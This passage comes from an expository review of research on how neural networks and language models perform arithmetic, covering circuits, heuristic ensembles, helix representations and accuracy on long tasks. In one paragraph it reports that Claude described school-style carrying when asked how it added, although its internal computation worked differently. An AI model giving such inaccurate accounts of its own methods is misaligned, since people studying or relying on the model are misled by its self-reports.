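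The two copies got 99.1 and 93.5 percent of table and column names right. Habibi and colleagues then used 100 examples to check whether changing a name in the schema changed the model's preferred answer, whether restoring the internal state at that name in one layer reversed the change, and whether the same layer worked across examples. The copy trained with the schema passed all three checks in 76 percent of cases, and the other copy in 59 percent.

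This is weaker support for checking mechanisms than it seems. Habibi and colleagues also found that the copies got 94.0 and 72.1 percent of commands completely right, a larger gap than the one between their pass rates. A pass rate of 59 percent is also high for a copy that never had a schema to read in training, so the checks may be detecting something less specific than schema reading. Removing the schema from the input separates the copies much more clearly. The copy trained to use it then got no commands completely right, while the other got 72.1 percent.

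In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for the rotation method in a different kind of network, a diffusion model, which produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. The model received pictures of two letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. Given C and D, it should draw F. Each pair and its reverse were either both in the training set or both left out, so the model could not answer an unseen pair by recalling its reverse. The earlier experiments split the pairs at random, so a table that ignored the order of the numbers could have answered about 30 percent of the unseen pairs this way.

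When each letter had one fixed picture, the model grokked, meaning it began to generalize long after it had fit its training pairs. Its internal values followed four frequencies, and a later step multiplied them as the trigonometric identities require. Kim and colleagues gave the model the correct result picture when they looked for where it represented the sum. That picture could itself reveal the sum, so it would be worth running the same analysis on a model that had only memorized its training pairs.

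Kim and colleagues then used 256 different pictures of each letter. The model now computed the sum in the early stages of drawing and refined the letter's appearance in the later ones. It could correct a wrong letter inserted early on, but not one inserted after a certain stage. They could predict that stage quite accurately from when the model's activity stopped being concentrated in a few frequencies. Arithmetic by rotation is therefore not limited to networks that choose from a list of answers, although they leave open whether their findings extend beyond modular addition.

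### From small networks to language models

Controlled training experiments show that a network can contain both stored answers and a general method at the same time, and that the method can replace the stored answers. Researchers could follow this change because they knew the rule, could list all 12,769 inputs and had only a few frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that larger models use more and larger circuits.

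There is also little reason to expect such a clean replacement in a language model. Even on modular addition, Zhong and colleagues found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel. In their survey of research on language models, Beckmann and Queloz conclude that general circuits coexist with simpler heuristics and memorized text. One model may therefore use a rule for some questions and stored answers for others. Studies of addition in pretrained models suggest that it may also use both for a single sum.

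## Circuits found inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Many read a small number such as 226 as a single token. To answer 226 − 68 without writing out steps, such a model must produce 158 in one pass through its layers. Researchers have traced parts of this calculation in several models, but they disagree about whether to call it an algorithm.

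### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by an algorithm or from memory. They concluded that the models do neither, and instead use a heuristic ensemble, or "bag of heuristics". Many partial rules each raise the scores of some answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. The researchers studied four openly available models without extra arithmetic training: Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion weights), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). Their most detailed results come from the smaller Llama.

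To find the parts that matter, they swapped internal values between problems:

1. Run the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and record the output of every part.
2. Run it on another problem, such as 226 − 68, but replace the output of one part with the recorded output.
3. Measure how much this lowers the probability of 158 and raises the probability of 38.

A few attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, bring the numbers and the operation of an arithmetic problem to the last position. Layers of neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside this circuit with its average value over many arithmetic problems, the circuit still accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. This figure is based on how the right answer's score compares with the highest score, so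 it isn't a success rate, and it covers only problems that the full model got right.

Each neuron responds to a learned pattern in its input and changes the model's internal state in proportion to its response. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get the answers right. One of them responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when both numbers are odd, or when one number falls in a certain range. Some neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers supply information to later layers rather than favouring any answer directly.

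Nikankin and colleagues defined categories of heuristics from such patterns. A program then matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one category. For a match, the problems that activated a neuron most had to overlap by just over 60 percent with those the heuristic predicted, so some neurons may fit their labels only loosely.

### How the votes combine

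Suppose three neurons respond to 226 − 68. The first is the real one for results from 150 to 180. The other two are invented for this example, and favour results from 140 to 165 and results that end in 8. If each vote counts as one point, some of the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | From 140 to 165 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
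| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 172 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 gets all three votes, although no single neuron identifies it. Without the second neuron, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. A real model has many more votes, which differ in strength, so losing one usually matters less.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other problems. For each problem, they also worked out which heuristics should apply and switched off neurons belonging to those heuristics. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons belonging to other heuristics.

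In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had, on average, more neurons with matching heuristics than the problems it got right. The model had been expected to fail where too few heuristics applied. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, so the mistakes resemble a small shortfall in support more than a missing entry in a lookup table.

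The ensemble also develops differently from the rotation method in small networks. In copies of Pythia saved at different stages of training, heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. But the earliest copy examined could already do arithmetic well, so the model might have used a different method before that point.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more orderly method in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 98.0 percent.

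In these models, the internal states for different numbers lie roughly on a helix. A simple version would be like a spiral staircase with ten steps per turn. A step's height gives the size of the number and its position around the turn gives the last digit, so 46 is directly above 36. The models' helix combines one line for size with four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that GPT-J uses this structure by replacing its internal state for a number with the nine values that describe the number's place on the helix. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the model's own internal state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work.

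They propose that the models add by turning the circles, as the small networks do. For 36 + 59, the circle of ten makes 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 turns and stops at 5, the last digit of the answer. The circle of 100 makes 0.95 of a turn and stops at 95. Suppose the model then scored answers as Nanda and colleagues' network does, with all four circles counting equally. The right answer would score 4, 85 and 105 would score about 3.8, and 94 would score only about 1.1 because it is opposite 95 on the smallest circle. A model that added this way should therefore be more likely to miss by ten than by one.

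In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they accept that the clock method may be one of several methods the model combines. The helix mattered less in Llama 3.1 than in the other models. In GPT-J, it explained some tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, less well than a generic summary of the internal state did.

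The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even results implements a heuristic, but it also helps represent a position on the circle with period two. Which description fits depends on the level at which the model is examined, as with the Pentium's divider.

The sizes of the circles seem to come from how people write numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that a model trained to add in base 10 represented remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and one trained in base 15 did so for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, tests for such remainders did no better than chance. The suggested reason is that 10 and 15 each split into smaller factors with no common divisor above 1, while 16 does not.

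### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It uses the same adder for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Llama 3.1 also represents the months on a circle of twelve, so it could instead find the answer by moving round that circle.

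They showed this by transferring part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they moved the state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. Moving the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14. The state also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

Sometimes the transfer produced 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds place for calendar questions. The circles they found repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on all of them.

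Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead left it at 86 percent. The questions about months depend mainly on 16 of the 28 neurons, and those about weekdays on 15. Each neuron belongs to a group that handles one circle. Switching off just the two neurons for odd and even results made the right answer less likely and its neighbours more likely.

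The model correctly answered 82 percent of the questions about months for intervals of up to a year, and most of its mistakes occurred when the answer passed December. For longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, its adder often computed the right total, but the model then made an error converting that total to a month. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal state from wrongly answered questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the right total in 63 percent of cases.

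### Rough size and last digit in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. To make it easier to analyse, they built a replacement that imitates the model's neurons with 30 million simpler units called features. They then tested their findings by changing the corresponding values in the real model.

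Researchers found that a language model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other detects that the numbers end in 6 and 9 and looks up the last digit of the sum, which is 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only has to be accurate to within about five to leave 95 as the answer. This method doesn't need a separate carry, because the estimate already includes it.

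The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in the digit table pupils memorize. It applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, counting both orders. It is also active in text with no visible sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

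Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school. The paper suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating them. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it uses an algorithm.

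Stored answers and intermediate steps can also occur together outside arithmetic. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first represents Texas and then finds Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. But they found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

### Carries inside the model and on the page

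The addition method taught in school depends on carries, so a model that uses it should represent them. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) looked for them in an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 by training a simple classifier, or probe, on the internal state at each of its 32 layers. Probes could detect the structure of the problem by about layer 14, carries and the sum almost perfectly by layer 19, and the separate digits of the answer only after about layer 28. The correct answer first became the model's leading candidate between layers 23 and 31.

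Yan takes this order as evidence of computation instead of memorization. But the addition method taught in school produces the digits before the complete sum. The probes for the sum also only had to distinguish ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509, so the last digit alone would have been enough. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested whether changing the carry inside a model changes its answer. In 34 + 25, for example, adding a carry to the tens column should change 59 to 69. Dalton made similar changes in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, using 64 pairs of problems. A method that searches for the relevant part of the internal state produced the predicted answer once in an early version of the model and eight times in the final version, while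 directly swapping internal values never produced it.

Probes could still detect the carries. Feucht and colleagues succeeded with a related search method on whole sums, so the failure may mean that Olmo doesn't add column by column. Dalton notes that the experiments may also have targeted the wrong place or been based on a wrong assumption about how the model represents a carry.

Carries seem to matter more when the model writes them down. Dalton compared three successive versions of a model, trained first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with rewards for correct answers. On problems where the final version finished its answer, writing out the steps raised its accuracy by 6.2 points. The earlier versions also benefited more from its written steps than from their own. Blocking access to statements about carries changed later predictions more in the second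 and third versions than in the first. But the second version's accuracy did not rise comparably, so relying on the right steps was not enough.

### Table, algorithm or something else?

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict a model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. A set of such cues could be a compressed table, an unfamiliar algorithm or a third kind of procedure. To tell which, it helps to look at how many cues there are, how much they overlap, whether the model reuses them in other tasks, and what pattern its errors follow.

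The small number of neurons is weaker evidence against a lookup table than it seems. There are 500,500 subtractions of whole numbers from 0 to 999 with non-negative answers, far too many for each to have its own neuron among the 3,200. But each neuron in the smaller Llama has about 12,000 weights. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, 3,200 neurons could hold about 140 million bits, and the answers take only 5 million.

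Parts shared by many answers are better evidence against a plain table. If the neuron for results from 150 to 180 responds as described, it contributes to 25,885 of those subtractions. A compressed table can also share parts among answers, as the three-bit device does by storing answers as sums. But that device can store any answers, whereas combining neurons for ranges and last digits works only because arithmetic is regular. If the answers were random numbers, the problems with results from 150 to 180 would be scattered over the grid, and no simple pattern in the inputs would identify them.

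The strongest reason to call the ensemble a table is that it might have to grow in proportion to the largest result. Votes for the last digit work for numbers of any size, but each range covers only certain results. With ranges of ten numbers, a model needs 100 of them for results up to 999 and 1,000 for results up to 9,999. Wider, overlapping ranges reduce the number needed, but it still grows proportionally. If the model represents size with circles instead, it can cover ten times as many numbers by adding a few larger circles, so the ensemble would grow like an algorithm. Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Kantamneni and Tegmark could test how the ensemble grows, because they used only numbers that fit in one token.

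Reusing the same circuit for several tasks suggests an algorithm rather than a lookup table. Llama does not have separate tables for months, weekdays and hours, and Claude's digit sums contribute to citations as well as arithmetic. However, models share much less between addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation were important for that operation only. Reuse alone also doesn't show how the adder works, because a table of sums could serve several tasks, as Levesque's does.

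The errors suggest limited precision. The three models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied all did worse on larger numbers, and switching off Llama's two neurons for odd and even results made neighbouring answers more likely. If an entry in a lookup table were damaged, there would be no reason to expect a nearby number. But the same near misses can come from either an imprecise algorithm or a set of heuristics that falls short of being an algorithm.

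Several partial rules can together carry out an exact operation. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. In Gemma 2, a model from Google, several attention heads each supply part of the extra step. For a sum x, one head makes x + 1 more likely, another makes all larger digits more likely, and others make x or x − 1 less likely. Together, they add one. Switching off six of these heads reduced accuracy on the altered task from 86 percent to zero, and the model went back to giving ordinary sums. The same mechanism also contributed to addition in base 8 and to a simple letter cipher.

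*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that language models are distinctive because many mechanisms of uneven reliability work in parallel. It compares a model to a jury whose members leave notes for one another and whose verdict doesn't depend on any particular juror. A model may therefore reach a right answer through poor reasoning, or a wrong one despite having a sound procedure, as with Llama on questions about months. This is a good reason to keep heuristic ensembles as a separate category, since neither a lookup table nor school addition normally has so many redundant parts.

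But "ensemble" describes how the parts are arranged, and an ensemble can be more or less general. If its shared steps cover the whole domain, it is a general algorithm, even if it looks strange. Llama 3.1 comes close for sums below 100, where it gets 98 percent right and uses an adder that it reuses elsewhere. The evidence is weaker for three-digit arithmetic with all four operations, where the heuristics are more varied and nobody has shown that the same parts would cover larger numbers.

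### How much of a model the circuits explain

Even for addition, these studies cover a narrow range. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000, and Feucht and colleagues used ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. Some models, such as Gemma 2, split numbers into single digits and need further steps to combine them. Feucht and colleagues examined only one model and did not test questions that count backwards, such as four months before July. They also did not trace how the model converts 14 to February, the step where many of its errors arise.

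The methods also limit what researchers see. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit using only problems the model got right, and chose the categories of heuristics themselves. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without saying how common those mechanisms are. According to Anthropic, the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and understanding the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours.

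Zhao cautions that a successful explanation may not be the only one. That caution also applies here, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* makes the same point about its own weighted cues. To choose between two mechanisms that fit every test so far, researchers need a new intervention, or inputs on which the predictions differ.

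## Behavioural tests of language models on altered and longer tasks

Few people outside the companies that sell the leading language models can examine their internal values, but anyone can choose what to ask them. Two procedures that give the same answers to ordinary questions may give different answers to some others. A tester can look for such questions by changing a familiar task while keeping its rule, or by making the task longer.

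### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar forms

Addition in base 9 uses the same column method as in base 10, except that it carries at nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 35, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83, whereas a model that has only stored base 10 sums will answer 82.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues used this test in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), along with others such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but made many more mistakes in other bases, though it still did much better than guessing. The researchers concluded that such models have some general skill but also rely on procedures that suit only the usual version of a task.

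Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but similar results are still hard to interpret. A pupil who understands column addition also makes more mistakes in base 9, because the digit sums learned at school no longer apply. IBM's 1620 also needed new digit sums for each base. A drop in accuracy therefore means some part of the procedure is specific to the familiar version, and the tester still has to find out which.

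A milder change alters only the wording, such as asking "Which city is France's capital?" instead of "What is the capital of France?" Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave more than twenty models several versions of each question. They call a question brittle for a model if the model gets some versions right and others wrong. For the typical model, 20 to 24 percent of questions were brittle on two mathematics tests and a test of using software tools. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 55 percent were brittle.

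Some of this could be chance, because models usually generate words partly at random. To check, Faghih and colleagues repeated questions to four older or smaller models, first in the same words and then in different words. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the results varied more when the wording changed. For example, when the 8-billion-weight Qwen 3 answered the same TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6 percent of the time with identical wording and 17.2 percent of the time with different wordings. A lookup table with answers stored under particular phrases would behave this way, but so would a sound procedure that sometimes starts from a wrong interpretation of the question.

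### Right once and right every time

Newer models still make mistakes on very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of answers right on a single try. A model passed a family only if it answered all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 times out of 16 (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent.

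Some gap between single-answer accuracy and the family pass rate is inevitable, because a model that got 3 percent of answers wrong at random would pass only 61 percent of families. The actual pass rates are much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 percent of single answers right and passed 92.4 percent of families, so it must have got an average of four or five of the 16 answers wrong in each family it failed.

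The gap is weak evidence of whether the models follow rules. A complete lookup table would pass every family, while a person who adds by the school method but slips once in fifty sums would get all 16 right only 72 percent of the time. Consistency therefore measures how reliable a system is, whichever kind of procedure it uses. The variants are more informative than the repeats, because a lookup table that held only the original questions would fail the variants. But the family score combines variants and repeats, so a low score could come from errors on either.

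Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't describe performance on easy questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt at the exam, so errors on it don't necessarily mean that the test-taker can't count.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 percent of all errors, and miscounted objects 23 percent. More reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual perception test, counting accuracy stayed between 4.6 and 27.5 percent even among models with much better overall scores. The natural explanation is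 that the models can count but can't reliably pick out the objects. A tester could check this by having them count the same objects in a written list.

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) uses other visual tests to examine whether models lack rules or merely apply them unreliably. Models did best on questions that mainly required direct observation and worse as the questions required more steps. On the fourth of five levels, one model got 18 percent right, less than the 23.5 percent a program could get by always giving the same answer. A model that lacked the rule for combining the steps would do badly here, but so might one that had the rule and made a small mistake at each step.

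### Competence and performance

This is the difference between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky drew in linguistics in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance without changing what a speaker knows. For example, "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English, but most listeners lose track of it. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died.

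Almost nobody can multiply two 30-digit numbers in their head, because the method requires calculating 900 single-digit products and keeping track of the totals. People who know the method can do it on paper without learning anything new about multiplication. The paper only adds memory, so their failure without it was one of performance.

Every physical system needs this allowance, because each has finite memory, limited time and parts that sometimes fail. A pocket calculator adds, although it can't show a sum too long for its display. If a system had to be right for all whole numbers, however long, to count as adding, no person or machine would qualify.

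But the same allowance could excuse any failure, so no test result could count against a claim that relies on it. A defender of the 14-entry odd-or-even list could say that it implements the general rule but lacks the memory for a fourth digit. A defender of a machine that answers 5 to every sum could say that it implements addition but interference constantly corrupts its answers.

The excuse that a system failed because it lacked some resource can be tested if it names the resource and predicts what will happen when the system gets more of it. A person given pencil and paper can solve longer problems, but extra memory doesn't help a lookup table until somebody adds more answers. The same test also guards against treating one wrong answer to a long problem as proof that a model has no method at all, as critics sometimes do.

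### Slips, gaps and missing rules

Tests of longer problems can look at how accuracy falls, what the wrong answers look like, and whether extra working space helps. For addition, three possible systems should behave as follows:

| How the system gets its answers | Accuracy on longer numbers | Typical wrong answer | Effect of more working space |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has stored the sums of short numbers | Collapses just beyond the stored lengths | Unrelated to the right answer | None |
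| It adds by columns but has one wrong digit sum | Falls gradually | Wrong wherever that pair of digits occurs | None |
| It adds by columns but sometimes slips | Falls gradually | Wrong in one column or carry, often a different one on each attempt | Fewer mistakes |

A gradual decline is therefore not enough to identify the cause. If a system has the wrong value for 7 + 8 and 8 + 7, about 2 percent of columns will contain one of those pairs, so it will get about 82 percent of ten-digit sums and 36 percent of fifty-digit sums right, even though it makes no random slips. Repeating a sum would reveal the fault, because the same column would be wrong every time.

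A model's wrong answers can help show how it adds numbers. The right answer to 478 + 256 is 734. Forgetting the carry from the ones column gives 724, and forgetting both carries gives 624. If most of a model's mistakes are of this kind, it is probably adding column by column. An answer such as 193 would suggest that the model either didn't use this method or made a much larger error in applying it.

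Extra working space is a less certain test for language models than for people, because writing out more steps also creates more opportunities for mistakes. In one comparison, Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen 3 models for MMLU's exam questions. Average accuracy fell by 3 points, and the share of questions the models got right in every wording fell by 10.9 points. Most of the questions test knowledge rather than a long procedure, so the result doesn't contradict the pencil example. But a model may still have the method even if extra reasoning doesn't help it.

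### A formula for errors on long tasks

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, first released in January 2026, Raju and Netrapalli proposed a formula for how accuracy should fall as tasks get longer if a model has learned the procedure but carries it out imprecisely. They studied tasks that repeat one simple operation many times, such as adding long numbers or reversing a list. Each step needs only a few pieces of the input. A transformer finds those pieces with its attention mechanism, which gives every earlier token some weight. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the small weights on irrelevant tokens introduce errors, that these errors build up with length, and that the answer is wrong when the total error crosses a threshold.

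The derivation has four steps:

1. Compare the model with an imaginary transformer of the same design that does the task perfectly. The error is the difference between their internal results just before they choose a token.
2. Split the largest error in a run into q independent parts, one for each direction in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Assume that each part follows a bell curve centred on zero.
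3. Let c be the length of the task. If the small errors all push the same way, the typical total grows in proportion to c, and its square in proportion to c².
4. The whole answer is right if the sum of the squares of the q parts stays below the threshold. The accuracy a is the probability of this.

The result is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here r measures the noise per token. The function γ(x, y) is the area under the curve tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to t = y, and Γ(x) is the area under the same curve from zero to infinity. The fraction is therefore the share of cases in which the error stays below the threshold. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

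With q = 2 and r = 0.0001, it can be compared with a simpler theory in which every step has the same independent chance of going wrong. For the comparison, that chance is set so that the two theories agree at length 100:

| Length of task | Accuracy by the formula | Accuracy with independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |
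| 400 | 6.1% | 16.0% |

According to the formula, a model can be almost perfect on short tasks and then get worse quickly as they get longer. Only the amount of accumulated noise changes between lengths 50 and 200, but someone who saw only those two scores might think the model's method had stopped working. For very long tasks, accuracy falls roughly as c to the power −q, so with q = 2, doubling the length divides accuracy by about four.

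Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted nearly every combination of model and task well, while the theory of independent slips did not fit. The formula even worked for reversing a list, a task so simple that a model that fails on a long list probably still knows the rule.

A good fit is limited evidence for the explanation because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task. Raju and Netrapalli also found that the formula fits the data about equally well if they assume that the small errors partly cancel out, which makes the squared error grow in proportion to c instead of c². They prefer c² because it gives smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret as the number of likely wrong turns.

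For ordinary addition, Flash and DeepSeek followed the curve, but Gemini Pro didn't fit it at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths, whereas the formula assumes a single procedure. They then gave the models a fixed procedure that split each number into a list of digits, combined the digits step by step and recorded each intermediate result. They avoided the word "addition" so that the models would be less likely to use methods they had already learned. All three models then followed the curve.

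This is good evidence that Pro's errors depend on which procedure it follows. It is only indirect evidence that Pro had been switching methods before, because the new instructions also changed how much it wrote down. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, show a similar pattern. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that agents choose similar kinds of action each time they attempt a task but vary the order. So a system may be able to carry out a general algorithm and still not use it consistently.

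Binary addition, another altered task, uses the same column method as decimal addition and a much smaller table of digit sums, yet all three models did worse on it. Missing digit sums are probably not the cause. Raju and Netrapalli's explanation would be that long strings of ones and zeros are hard to tell apart.

If confusion between similar tokens causes the errors, labelling the tokens should help. For multiplication, Raju and Netrapalli told Flash to write each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, with the power of x marking each digit's place. With this prompt, Flash did better than either it or the stronger Gemini Pro had done with the ordinary prompt. The polynomial form gave Flash a way to keep its place, as a pencil does for a person, but no new digit products.

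### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started the best-known argument about long tasks. They tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and rearranging blocks.

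The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they could have written more. Giving them an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a fundamental limit and do not reliably carry out exact algorithms.

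Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), arguing that the tests were at fault. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At about ten tokens per move, the list for fifteen disks would take about 330,000 tokens, but the models were limited to about 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves for fifteen disks, the models succeeded.

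The output limit can't explain all the failures, because the list of moves for ten disks takes only about 10,000 tokens and the models were failing at that size. The programs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model may have memorised the solution.

Lawsen's more damaging objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had included unsolvable versions of the river puzzle and counted them as failures of the models. In the puzzle, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the work in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable versions, models solved puzzles with more than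 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models failed at around eight disks even when they could give their moves in small batches, so they had some difficulty besides the length of the answer.

Neither objection applies to one of the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a tower of five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed on the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had rarely seen the larger river puzzles in training. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since finding the next move in the river puzzle requires more search. Still, the result suggests that the model's skill depended partly on how familiar the puzzle was.

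Raju and Netrapalli's version of the Tower of Hanoi removes several of these problems. They always used ten disks and asked only for the first c moves, so they could vary the length without changing the puzzle. They labelled the disks at random, which made a memorized list of moves useless. The prompt also supplied a rule for choosing the disk: write the number of the move in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, but it followed the same curve as in the other tasks. Small errors in a known procedure would therefore be enough to produce the collapse, even without a point at which reasoning stops.

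If that explanation is right, catching the errors as they occur should prevent the collapse. Meyerson and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and gave each call only the current position, the strategy and one move to make. They ran several calls for every move and chose the answer by vote. The system solved a tower of 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the result isn't evidence that the model could have planned the solution itself. It does mean that the model could apply the rule just as well at move 900,000 as at move 9, provided that each call started fresh and voting corrected occasional errors.

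The broader claim that reasoning fails on long problems also no longer holds for newer models. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In formal verification, a program called a proof checker checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. The checker also lets a system find its mistakes and try again, which the Apple tests did not allow.

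### What the answers can establish

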